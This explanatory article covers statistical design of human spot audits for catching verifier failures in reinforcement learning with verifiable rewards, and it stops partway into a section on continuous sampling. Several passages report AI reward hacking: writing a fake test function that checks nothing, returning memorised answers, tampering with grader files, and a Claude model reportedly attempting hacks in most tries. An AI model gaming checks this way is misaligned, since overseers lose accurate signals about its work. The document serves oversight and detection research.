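# Sampling and targeting human spot audits to detect rare verifier failures

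## What a spot audit samples and what it can reveal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and a program called the *verifier* accepts or rejects the attempt. The training algorithm rewards accepted attempts, which makes them more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, where an automated check costs far less than an hour of an expert's time. But verifiers sometimes accept incorrect work, and people can examine only a small share of what passes. A *spot audit* is a careful human check of a sample of outputs to test the verifier's verdicts.

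In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) group verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers match a final answer against a key, execution-based checkers run a program against tests, and model-based verifiers use another language model to judge the output. Any of them can wrongly reject or accept an output. A strict answer checker may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and a thin test suite may accept a program that fails on an untested input. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongful acceptances that the model being trained can learn to trigger may stall learning or make it collapse.

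### From verdict to reward

A *rollout* is one complete output that the model samples for a task during training. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model samples several rollouts for the same task, and the algorithm scores each one against this *group*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi put it, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. In a group of eight rollouts where the verifier accepts two, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted rollout therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update makes the accepted rollouts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The formula doesn't use correctness, so if one of the two accepted rollouts is wrong, it gets the same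 advantage as the correct one. The model then tends to produce more like it, and the verifier accepts those too.

A *verifier failure* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and the *failure rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Some failures are *reward hacks*, in which the output exploits the check instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies a clear case with problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt mentions that the grader will call a function named `run_tests()` but never shows that function, so the model can write its own version, which the grader then runs. A program receives 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the model's own, so a wrong solution with a test function that checks nothing gets the full 3.5. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that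 when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained in the same kind of environment, 24.2% of its rollouts were hacks after 80 steps without audits.

Other failures involve no exploit. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that scored 100 on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. It solves the main problem, then runs an unnecessary loop whose length grows with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries. The official tests had no input that made this loop too slow, but an auditing agent created one by putting all 200,000 entries into one group. That input is legal and forces 40 billion iterations, so the program runs out of time.

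### What the training record leaves open

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, under certain conditions, a developer cannot catch verifier failures by watching the run without auditing anything, however closely they watch. The developer in their proof sees every prompt, rollout and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but has no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

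R = 1 means that the verifier accepts an output, and c = 1 means that the output is correct. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so c ≤ R for every output. They consider every way of labelling outputs as correct or wrong that is consistent with this assumption. All of these labellings mark rejected outputs as wrong, but they can label accepted outputs in any way.

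By Proposition 4.1, an alarm that depends only on the training record has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Suppose the same training procedure runs in two worlds, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong, with the same starting model and random draws. The first prompt, rollout and verifier verdict are the same in both worlds, so the model update is too. By induction, the records match at every later step, so the alarm goes off equally often in both worlds.

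According to Proposition 4.2, knowing that failures exist does not help to locate them. If a labelling of the accepted outputs includes both correct outputs and failures, swapping the two groups produces a second labelling that also contains failures and fits the same record. A monitor that judges a given accepted output will give the same answer under both labellings, and that answer is wrong under exactly one of them. The monitor's error probabilities under the two labellings therefore add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more.

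The mirror-image labelling also rules out guaranteed repair (Proposition 4.3). A controller might add a correction to each update to make failures less probable without making correct outputs less probable. The correction has the same effect on failures under one labelling as on correct outputs under the other, so no controller that uses only the record can guarantee success under both.

How much this rules out depends almost entirely on the phrase "only the record", which bans outside information. The assumption about wrongful rejections matters little, since allowing them adds more labellings and leaves the awkward pairs in place. Moya and colleagues rule out only a guarantee that holds across every labelling, so some monitors may still work on some tasks. Anyone who reads a program and notices a `run_tests()` that checks nothing is using knowledge of what the task required, and that knowledge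 excludes many of the labellings. A second language model that reads the code may have such knowledge too. The propositions therefore apply mainly to reward curves, acceptance rates and gradient statistics used by themselves, and hardly apply to a competent reader.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates how badly a curve can mislead. A small model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included hacked answers, so the hack was present from the start. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs on test prompts, while only 2.2% were correct. A person reading one randomly chosen accepted output would have had about a 98% chance of finding a failure.

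A spot audit establishes whether an output is correct, which the record does not show. One confirmed failure proves that the verifier is not always right. A clean audit proves only that the audited output is correct, so even after a thousand of them, every unaudited output could still be wrong. That becomes implausible only if the auditor chose the thousand at random, because a random sample would be very unlikely to miss so many failures.

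What a spot audit reveals also depends on the auditor. *Auditor sensitivity* is the probability that an auditor who examines a verifier failure recognises it, and in practice it is below one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on training environments as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

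### Units and denominators

An auditor can examine a single action (such as one command an agent runs), a whole rollout, or a task together with its verifier. The measured failure rate depends on this choice. A hypothetical run has 100 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 1,600 rollouts in all. The verifier accepts 400 rollouts, including 20 failures, and rejects no correct ones. All 20 failures come from two tasks. Every rollout has 25 actions, and each failure results from one action.

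| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among all actions | 20 / 40,000 | 0.05% |
| Failures among all rollouts | 20 / 1,600 | 1.25% |
| Failures among wrong rollouts | 20 / 1,220 | 1.6% |
| Tasks with at least one failure | 2 / 100 | 2% |
| Failures among accepted outputs | 20 / 400 | 5% |

Had the same 20 failures fallen on 20 different tasks, the task figure would be 20% and the others would not move.

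Published figures differ in this way. Li and colleagues divide hacks by all rollouts. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which can be very different from the failure rate. They cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At those error rates, about 4% of accepted outputs would be failures if the model under training answered 90% of problems correctly, and about 62% would be if it answered 20% correctly.

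Numerators need the same care. Deng and colleagues also count a program as a hack if it passes the real tests but comes with a `run_tests()` that is too lenient. This is a reasonable way to track a model's tendency to cheat, but these cases aren't verifier failures, because the accepted program works.

The unit also affects how much auditors can learn from a sample. In an audit for *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model, the developers confirmed a hack only where they could trace the manipulation to a specific action, but they counted whole rollouts. They found four hacked rollouts among 4,352, or 0.09%, and all four were attempts at the same task. Repairing that task might remove every known case, and an auditor who skipped it would have found none. Sixteen rollouts of one task are not sixteen independent tests of the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, verifier errors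 had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, though shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

### How common failures are

One of the most careful counts of faulty programs that passed their tests comes from AtCoder, a programming-contest site that uses hidden tests to accept or reject submissions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) took up to 200 accepted programs for each of 106 problems, 20,375 in all. Given the problem statement and one reference solution, a coding agent wrote up to 50 inputs designed to break faulty programs. A program counted as buggy only if it disagreed with the consensus of eight accepted solutions on an input that passed a separate validity check. Of 729 reproducible disagreements, the researchers withdrew 125 because a larger pool of accepted programs agreed with the suspect program, and another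 15 because the outputs differed only by rounding.

That left 589 buggy programs, or 2.9% of the sample. They came from 74 of the 106 problems, so about 70% of the test suites had let through at least one bad program. The 2.9% is a lower bound for the sample. With four more agents under the same rules, the total rose to 906, or 4.4%, and the most productive single agent had certified only about two thirds of those. Xie and colleagues also left out programs that are only too slow, like the one from the Olympiad. The figure describes only the sample, which covers 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems, and not AtCoder as a whole. The rate in a training run could be quite different, because people wrote these programs for contests, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever gaps the tests leave.

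Some reported figures are higher, but they use other denominators. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training mix during a review in spring 2026, but the problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with verifier failures is smaller by an unknown amount. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review by the software company Cursor of a Claude model's work on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. Whether a copied fix that works is "wrong" depends on what the designers wanted to reward. Rogero also quotes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that another Claude model tried to hack, including unsuccessful tries, in about 80% of its attempts on one early set of tasks.

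### Three aims and a running example

An auditor may want to find at least one failure, to estimate the failure rate, or to correct the training run. These aims require different samples. In an invented example, a verifier has accepted 100,000 outputs, of which 200 (0.2%) are failures. An automated signal flags 5,000 of the outputs as suspicious, and 100 of these (2%) are failures. The other 95,000 contain the remaining 100 failures (about 0.105%). The signal divides the outputs into two *strata*, or non-overlapping classes. Its *lift*, the failure rate among flagged outputs divided by the overall rate, is 10.

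An auditor who needs only one example of a failure, perhaps to find and close a loophole, should search the flagged outputs, where one in 50 is a failure, compared with one in 500 overall. The auditor doesn't need to justify how the output was selected, because the selection method doesn't affect whether a confirmed failure is real.

Estimating the failure rate requires every accepted output to have a known, positive *inclusion probability*, the chance that the sampling design selects it for audit. Five hundred audits among the flagged outputs would find about ten failures, but the resulting 2% rate applies only to flagged outputs. The sample gives no information about the 100 failures among the other 95,000 outputs, which had no chance of selection. Five hundred random draws from all 100,000 outputs would represent the whole run but contain only one failure on average.

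Audits can correct training only if each verdict arrives before the algorithm uses the reward. For this purpose, some failures also matter more than others. In a group of eight, a wrong output has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.58 if five others are accepted too. Li and colleagues choose which groups to audit partly on this basis, using a stronger automated check instead of a human auditor, and lower the reward of each hack they catch. In the running example, correcting rewards using only audits of flagged outputs would leave the 100 unflagged failures with their full reward.

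## How many random audits it takes to find a rare failure

In the running example, 200 of 100,000 accepted outputs are failures, so 500 random audits find one failure on average. But 37% of samples that size would contain no failures, and an auditor who drew one could easily conclude that the verifier was sound. It is safer to choose the desired chance of finding at least one failure, then calculate how many audits that requires.

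### The chance of at least one hit

If p is the failure rate, a randomly chosen accepted output is correct with probability 1 − p. Two random outputs are both correct with probability (1 − p)^2, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the sample contains a failure:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An auditor who wants this chance to equal a confidence level C, such as 95%, needs (1 − p)^n = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size, which the auditor rounds up:

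n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate p | Audits for 95% confidence | Audits for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Food inspectors use the same formula. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service's table *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) also gives 2,995 samples for a violation rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

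Nobody knows the true failure rate in advance, so the auditor uses the lowest rate that would matter. If the true rate is higher, the chance of finding at least one failure is greater than C. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 54% more audits, but a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. If each audit takes 20 minutes, the 1,497 audits for the running example take about 500 hours, and the 29,956 for a rate of 0.01% take about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work. Machines can sample for rarer failures than people can, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

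### The rule of three

If an auditor examines n random outputs and finds no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the rate at which this result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln(0.05), or 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The rule is close to the exact bounds in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), an industrial standard for samples without defects. For 1,500 clean items, the rule gives 0.2% and the exact bound is 0.1995%. For 30 items, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. Other confidence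 levels only replace the 3 in the rule, with 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *SignalCount* (2026), which estimates how many documents in a collection match a query, uses the 90% version when a sample contains no match, because an interval from zero to zero would imply too much certainty.

After 1,500 clean audits, the running example could still contain about 200 failures. A sample can also be clean by luck. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that 1,000 independent trials of an event with a probability of 0.5% produce no event about once in 150 attempts. A clean sample can support the claim that the failure rate is below some tolerance, with a known risk of error, but not that it is zero.

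The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many samples, not the probability that the rate is below the bound in a particular case. That probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the audit. For example, if the failure rate is either zero or 0.2%, and the two were equally likely before the audit, 1,497 clean audits leave about a 5% chance that the rate is 0.2%. If the auditor was instead 90% sure beforehand that there were failures, the same audits leave a 31% chance. Expecting failures is reasonable for many test suites, since Xie and colleagues found a buggy program that had been accepted for about 70% of the AtCoder problems they examined.

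The bound also applies only to outputs that could have been selected for audit. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, the researchers read every solution flagged by a language model or another automated check and assumed the rest were legitimate, so they describe their hacking rates as lower bounds. If they had also audited 300 random unflagged solutions and found no hacks, they could have put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of missed hacks among the unflagged solutions.

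A small upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures when a model produces far more outputs than anyone tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes this point about pre-deployment tests, which often use orders of magnitude fewer queries than the deployed model receives. If a run went on to produce ten million accepted outputs at the same failure rate, a bound of 0.2% would allow up to 20,000 failures.

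### Why the size of the run hardly matters

The formula for n doesn't contain N, the number of accepted outputs, because a random draw finds a failure with probability p whether the pool holds ten thousand outputs or ten million. The pool's size matters only because an auditor doesn't examine the same output twice. Each correct output removed slightly raises the share of failures among the rest, and with it the chance that the next draw finds one.

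The exact calculation uses the *hypergeometric* distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If D of the N outputs are failures, the first draw misses them with probability (N − D)/N, and the second, given that the first did too, with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these fractions for all n draws gives the chance that the sample contains no failures. With N = 100,000 and D = 200, that chance falls below 5% at 1,486 audits, compared with 1,497 under the simpler binomial formula. At the same failure rate of 0.2%, a pool of 10,000 outputs requires 1,390 audits and a pool of a million requires 1,496.

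A fixed percentage is a poor rule for choosing a sample, because the chance of finding a failure then depends on the size of the batch. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* describes buyers who inspect 10% of each delivery and refuse it if they find any defect. When 4% of the items are defective, a delivery of 50 gets through 81% of the time, but a delivery of 1,000 gets through less than 2% of the time. A developer who audits 1% of accepted outputs has the same problem. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the audit has an 18% chance of finding a failure in a run with 10,000 accepted outputs and an 87% chance in a run with 100,000.

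This assumes that the share of failures stays the same as the pool grows. If the number of failures is fixed, a larger pool does make them harder to find. If a million outputs contain 200 failures, the failure rate is 0.02%, and finding one with 95% confidence takes almost 15,000 audits.

### Passing or failing a whole batch

Manufacturers have long used random samples to decide whether to accept a delivery. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the statisticians Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Acceptance sampling is meant to decide what to do with a batch, or *lot*, not to estimate its quality.

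A basic acceptance-sampling plan has three numbers, (N, n, c). The inspector draws n random items from a lot of N and rejects the lot if more than c of them are defective. For a verifier, the lot could be all the outputs it accepted during one stretch of training. Because "accept" already describes the verifier's verdict, "pass" and "fail" are clearer terms for the audit's verdict on a lot. If a lot fails, the developer might pause the run, repair the verifier or discard some of the rewards.

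The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan gives the probability that a lot passes at each possible failure rate. For a large lot, this is the probability of finding between 0 and c failures in n independent draws:

chance of passing = sum over x = 0, …, c of [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Two points on the curve matter most, and NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines a risk at each. *Producer's risk* is the chance that a lot with an acceptable defect rate fails, and *consumer's risk* is the chance that a lot with an intolerable one passes. Both plans below have a consumer's risk of 5% at a failure rate of 0.2%, but they differ greatly in how likely they are to pass lots with lower failure rates.

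| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 1,497 audits, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 3,146 audits, up to two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.02% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.05% | 47% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A plan with c = 0 is called a *zero-acceptance plan* because a single defect fails the lot. Its main advantage is that it needs a much smaller sample than the standard plans. For this reason, Levinson (2018), in *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling*, recommends such plans to suppliers who are very confident in their quality. The auditor can also stop at the first failure, which takes about 100 audits on average at a failure rate of 1%, even though the plan calls for 1,497.

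The objection is that these plans fail many good lots. A lot with a failure rate of 0.02%, a tenth of the limit, fails the zero-acceptance plan 26% of the time but the larger plan only 3% of the time. In an example from *Statistical Quality Control*, buyers inspect five items from each lot of 50, and the factory's items are 4% defective on average. The plan rejects 18.5% of the lots, yet the lots that pass are still 3.6% defective, because the lots differ only by chance and those that fail are hardly worse than the others. Successive batches of outputs from one verifier may be just as similar, in which case discarding some of them would do little good unless someone also repaired the verifier.

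The seriousness of this objection depends on what the developer does after a failed audit. A lot that fails a zero-acceptance plan contains at least one verifier failure, provided the auditor judged it correctly. If the developer studies that failure and closes the loophole, little effort is wasted, because training may reinforce even a rare hack. If the developer instead throws away an expensive run, failing 26% of very good runs is hard to justify, and the additional 1,649 audits may be worth doing.

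Auditing in stages can reduce the number of audits needed. *Acceptance Sampling*, a teaching chapter, presents plans designed to pass at least 95% of lots with 1% defects and no more than 10% of lots with 8% defects. One plan examines 67 items and allows up to two defects. Another starts with 30 items, passes the lot if there are no defects, and fails it if there are more than two. If there are one or two, the inspector examines 60 more items and passes the lot if the total is still no more than two. At a defect rate of 1%, this two-stage plan takes about 45 inspections on average. A zero-acceptance plan, which allows no defects, would need only 28 inspections to meet the 10% limit for lots with 8% defects, but it would fail about a quarter of the lots with 1% defects.

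### Discovery sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic to look for fraud and other rare irregularities. *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes *discovery sampling*, in which the auditor specifies an intolerable error rate and the desired probability of finding at least one error if errors occur at that rate. In the guide's example, an auditor with 500 records, an intolerable rate of 1% and a desired probability of 95% needs to examine 225 records. The binomial formula, which ignores population size, would give 299. Population size matters here because the sample is nearly half the population.

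The auditor examines records until an error turns up or the sample runs out. If no error turns up, the auditor concludes that the error rate is below 1%. This procedure is the same as the zero-acceptance rule. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* applies it to contaminated surfaces and describes the procedure and the rule as different interpretations of one hypergeometric model.

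One error doesn't show that the rate is at least as high as the intolerable rate, although GAO also tells auditors that it does. If only one of the 500 records were wrong, a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 225 would still include it 45% of the time. One confirmed failure is a good reason to look further, but it is weak evidence of how common failures are.

Routine financial audits accept much higher error rates than the running example does. In the June 2024 edition of its *Financial Audit Manual*, GAO (2024) asks for a sample of 45 items with no deviations to support the claim, at 90% confidence, that staff depart from a required procedure, such as approving invoices, in no more than 5% of cases. GAO accepts 90% confidence because auditors also get evidence from other tests. One deviation is allowed if the sample has 78 items, and two if it has 105.

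GAO forbids an auditor who finds one deviation among 45 items from examining 33 more and using the table's rule for 78. Doing so would give a population with 5% deviations a second chance to pass, raising its probability of passing from 10% to 14%. Repeated checks of a continuing training run raise a similar problem.

*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes auditors who presume that an inventory complies with the rules and consider defects unusual. That presumption is harder to defend for a verifier used in reinforcement learning, because training rewards the model for any exploit it finds.

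### Auditors who miss failures

The sample sizes so far assume that an auditor recognises every failure. If auditor sensitivity is s, an audit reveals a failure only when the output is wrong and the auditor notices, which happens with probability ps. The required sample becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ps)

If the failure rate p is 0.2% and an auditor recognizes a share s = 0.7 of the failures they review, the number of audits needed for 95% confidence of finding one rises from 1,497 to 2,139. An auditor who stops at 1,497 has an 88% chance of finding a failure. With the same correction, the rule of three's upper bound after n audits with no failures found becomes about 3/(ns). ASTM includes this correction and gives the example of an inspector who checks 400 plastic parts and finds no defects. If the inspector misses one defect in ten, the 90% upper bound rises from 0.574% to 0.638%, about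 what a perfect inspector would get from 360 parts.

Since the result depends on the product ns, quicker audits can be better even if they are less sensitive. Suppose an auditor could halve the time per output, and so examine twice as many, but sensitivity would drop from 0.9 to 0.6. For every failure in a sample of the original size, the auditor would recognise 1.2 failures on average instead of 0.9. If sensitivity dropped to 0.4, the average would fall to 0.8 and the slower method would be better.

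A developer could estimate an auditor's sensitivity by mixing known failures into the auditor's work, but the estimate would be uncertain. If the auditor caught 14 of 20, the 95% lower bound on their sensitivity would be about one half, and planning for that bound takes about 3,000 audits. Average sensitivity can also hide a kind of failure that the auditor never recognises. An auditor who reads code without testing its speed might miss every program that fails only because it is too slow, like the Olympiad program in *Beyond the Verdict*, and more audits by the same method would not help.

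Under a zero-acceptance plan, one false alarm is enough to fail a flawless lot. If an auditor wrongly marks one correct output in a thousand as a failure, 1,497 audits of such a lot will produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found that error rates of just 1% greatly reduce a lot's chance of passing. A second auditor should confirm each reported failure before the lot fails. False alarms also distort estimates of the failure rate.

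### Rollouts of the same task

A simple random sample from all 100,000 outputs needs no correction for similar outputs, because the hypergeometric calculation is valid no matter how the failures cluster. But an auditor who has spent half an hour understanding a task may prefer to examine all its rollouts. Sampling this way loses some information, because rollouts of the same task tend to fail together.

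The *design effect* measures this loss. Let m be the number of rollouts audited per task and r the correlation between failures within a task. If each rollout contributes a variance v, the variance of the total for one task is mv + m(m − 1)rv. Without the correlation it would be mv. The ratio of the two is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 16 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,600 such audits estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 291 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for verifier errors in groups of eight, which would give a design effect of 4.7.

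The design effect is only an approximation when the goal is to find at least one failure. Suppose one task in 150 has a faulty verifier, and 30% of the accepted rollouts for those tasks are failures. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, and r is about 0.3. An auditor who examines 16 rollouts per task needs 450 tasks, or 7,200 rollouts, for a 95% chance of finding a failure. That is 4.8 times the 1,497 audits needed at one rollout per task, a little less than the 5.5 the formula gives.

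Spreading audits over tasks is thus best when the number of audits is fixed, but not always when the number of hours is. The table below assumes that an auditor needs 30 minutes to understand a task and 5 more minutes for each rollout. It multiplies the 1,497 audits by the design effect for r = 0.3 and rounds up to whole tasks.

| Rollouts audited per task | Design effect | Tasks | Rollouts | Hours |
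|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,497 | 1,497 | 873 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 712 | 2,848 | 593 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 515 | 8,240 | 944 |

Auditing a few rollouts per task takes the least time here, because the auditor has fewer new tasks to learn. If the auditor didn't need the first half hour to learn each task, one rollout per task would be best.

The number of tasks limits what an audit can show about new tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, contains 1,300 rollouts but only 20 tasks. If flaws belong to particular tasks, and the 20 were chosen at random, a clean audit of every rollout could show only that no more than about 14% of similar tasks have a flaw. More rollouts of the same tasks wouldn't improve that bound. Treating the rollouts as independent would instead bound the failure rate at about 0.23%. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning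 tasks to see whether agents take them, allows for such clustering in one of its analyses. It calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole dataset instances, keeping the runs on each one together.

### Several kinds of failure

A sample large enough to find some failure may still miss most kinds of failure. Suppose the 200 failures in the running example are 150 programs with a fake test function, 40 that return memorised answers and 10 that tamper with the grader's files. A random sample of 1,497 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 200. The chance of including at least one of each kind is about 89% for fake test functions, 45% for memorised answers and only 14% for file tampering.

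To have a 95% chance of finding the tampering, the auditor has to base the sample size on the tampering's own rate of 0.01%. The binomial formula gives 29,956 audits, but the exact calculation gives 25,886 because the sample is more than a quarter of all the outputs. If there were five unrelated kinds of failure, each this rare, a sample with a 95% chance of finding each one would have only about a 77% chance of finding all five.

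The sample size should therefore depend on the rarest kind of failure that matters, and frequency alone doesn't determine how much a failure matters. At a rate of 0.01%, a rounding error that affects one task may be harmless, but a way of tampering with the grader that works on every task is worth finding because the model could learn to use it everywhere.

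## Auditing a model that changes during training

Acceptance sampling is designed for a lot whose contents are fixed. Each training step changes the model, so an audit of one step's outputs doesn't limit the failure rate at later steps. If 1,497 random audits of the outputs from step 40 find no failures, the failure rate at that step was probably below 0.2%. But if it was just under 0.2% and then doubled every ten steps, it would reach about 3.2% by step 80.

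### When failures gain ground

Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which the failure rate rises (Proposition 3.2). They call every verifier failure a hack and treat training as a smooth climb along the exact gradient of the acceptance probability, with a verifier that never changes. They sort outputs into correct ones (G), failures (H) and rejected ones (N). Each group has an average score, written s_G, s_H or s_N: the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. If q is the failure rate, it rises exactly when

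(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, *leakage*, is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour failures over correct outputs. For example, correct programs might differ from rejected ones mainly in handling the examples printed in the prompt, while failures handle only those examples. Training that strengthens the handling of examples could then help failures more than it helps correct programs. Leakage can also be negative, which holds failures back. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It reflects the failures' own contribution to the reward gradient, which is proportional to their share of accepted outputs.

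While failures are rare, q is close to zero and the outcome depends almost entirely on leakage. If leakage is negative, a failure can stay rare for a long time, but the condition implies that, with the scores held fixed, failures start to become more common once q exceeds the size of the leakage divided by |s_H − s_G|². The starting share also mattered in a toy decision problem that Moya and colleagues simulated. When 10% of accepted outputs were failures at the start, training made correct outputs more common. At 30%, correct outputs first became more common and then less so, and at 50% they declined throughout.

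In the same analysis, the log-odds of failure, ln(q / (1 − q)), change at a rate equal to the left side of the condition multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance probability. While that product stays roughly constant, the odds grow exponentially, so a fixed doubling time is a reasonable first model for a rare failure. Calculating the product for a real run would require knowing which accepted outputs are wrong, so auditors can use the condition to explain growth but not to anticipate it.

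### How many failures occur before an audit finds one

Suppose auditors examine a constant fraction f of accepted outputs, select each one independently and recognise every failure they examine. Each failure then escapes with probability 1 − f, whichever step it comes from, and k failures all escape with probability (1 − f)^k. Setting this to 5% gives

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

This is the basic detection formula with f in place of the failure rate. For a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, about 300 must occur at f = 1%, or about 30 at f = 10%. The speed of growth doesn't affect this number, so the 300 failures could occur over a thousand steps or within one. If auditor sensitivity is s, the number becomes 3/(fs), or about 430 for s = 0.7 and f = 1%.

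How fast the failure rate grows determines how long those failures take to accumulate and how common they are by then. In a hypothetical run, the verifier accepts 1,000 outputs per step, and the failure rate starts at 0.01% and doubles every 10 steps.

| Audits per step | Fraction audited | Step when detection reaches 95% | Failure rate at that step | Expected failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
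| 10 | 1% | 77 | 2.1% | 309 |
| 20 | 2% | 67 | 1.0% | 154 |
| 100 | 10% | 44 | 0.21% | 30 |

Auditing ten times as many outputs per step detects the problem at a tenth of the failure rate, but only 33 steps earlier. When the failure rate grows exponentially, most failures are recent, so their total is roughly proportional to the current rate. A tenth of the rate is log2(10), or 3.3, doublings earlier, and each doubling takes 10 steps. Doubling the number of audits again brings detection forward by only another 10 steps. Even auditors who read all 1,000 outputs would not have a 95% chance of finding a failure until step 16, because there might be none to find before then.

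At 20 minutes per audit, the smaller programme takes 260 hours of auditing to reach step 77, and the larger one takes 1,500 hours to reach step 44. The extra work prevents the algorithm from rewarding about 280 more failures, if the developer stops training at once. A developer who saves the model regularly and can restart from an earlier version might reasonably choose the smaller programme.

Plant-health inspectors face the same problem with spreading infections. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, proposed a rule of thumb for how widespread a disease will be when inspectors first discover it, and found it robust in epidemic models and on data from real epidemics. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, include missed infections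 and delays. For an audit with n outputs per step, sensitivity s, growth rate r per step and a delay of d steps, their formula puts the failure rate at discovery, with 95% probability, below

3 × r × e^(rd) / (s × n)

A doubling time of 10 steps means r = 0.069. With ten audits per step, the limit is 2.1%, as in the table, if auditors recognise every failure and report it immediately. If they recognise only 70% of failures and take 10 steps to report them, the limit rises to 5.9%.

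Detection delays matter more when a problem grows quickly. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways to find an infection in British rhododendrons. Visual inspection cost £10 per plant and found 65% of infected plants, but only from about 14 days after infection. A test kit cost £16 per plant and found 53%, but worked from three days after infection. Finding the infection equally early cost 1.9 times as much with the kit, because the infection takes about 210 days to double and detecting it 11 days sooner helps little. In the invented training run, a 10-step delay doubles the number of audits needed. Auditors with a long backlog may therefore do better to read the newest outputs first.

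### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories with conveyor belts also lack natural lots. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a continuous sampling plan for them, known as CSP-1. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector examines every item until i in a row are free of defects, then examines only a fraction f of the items. If the inspector finds a defect while sampling, they go back to examining every item.

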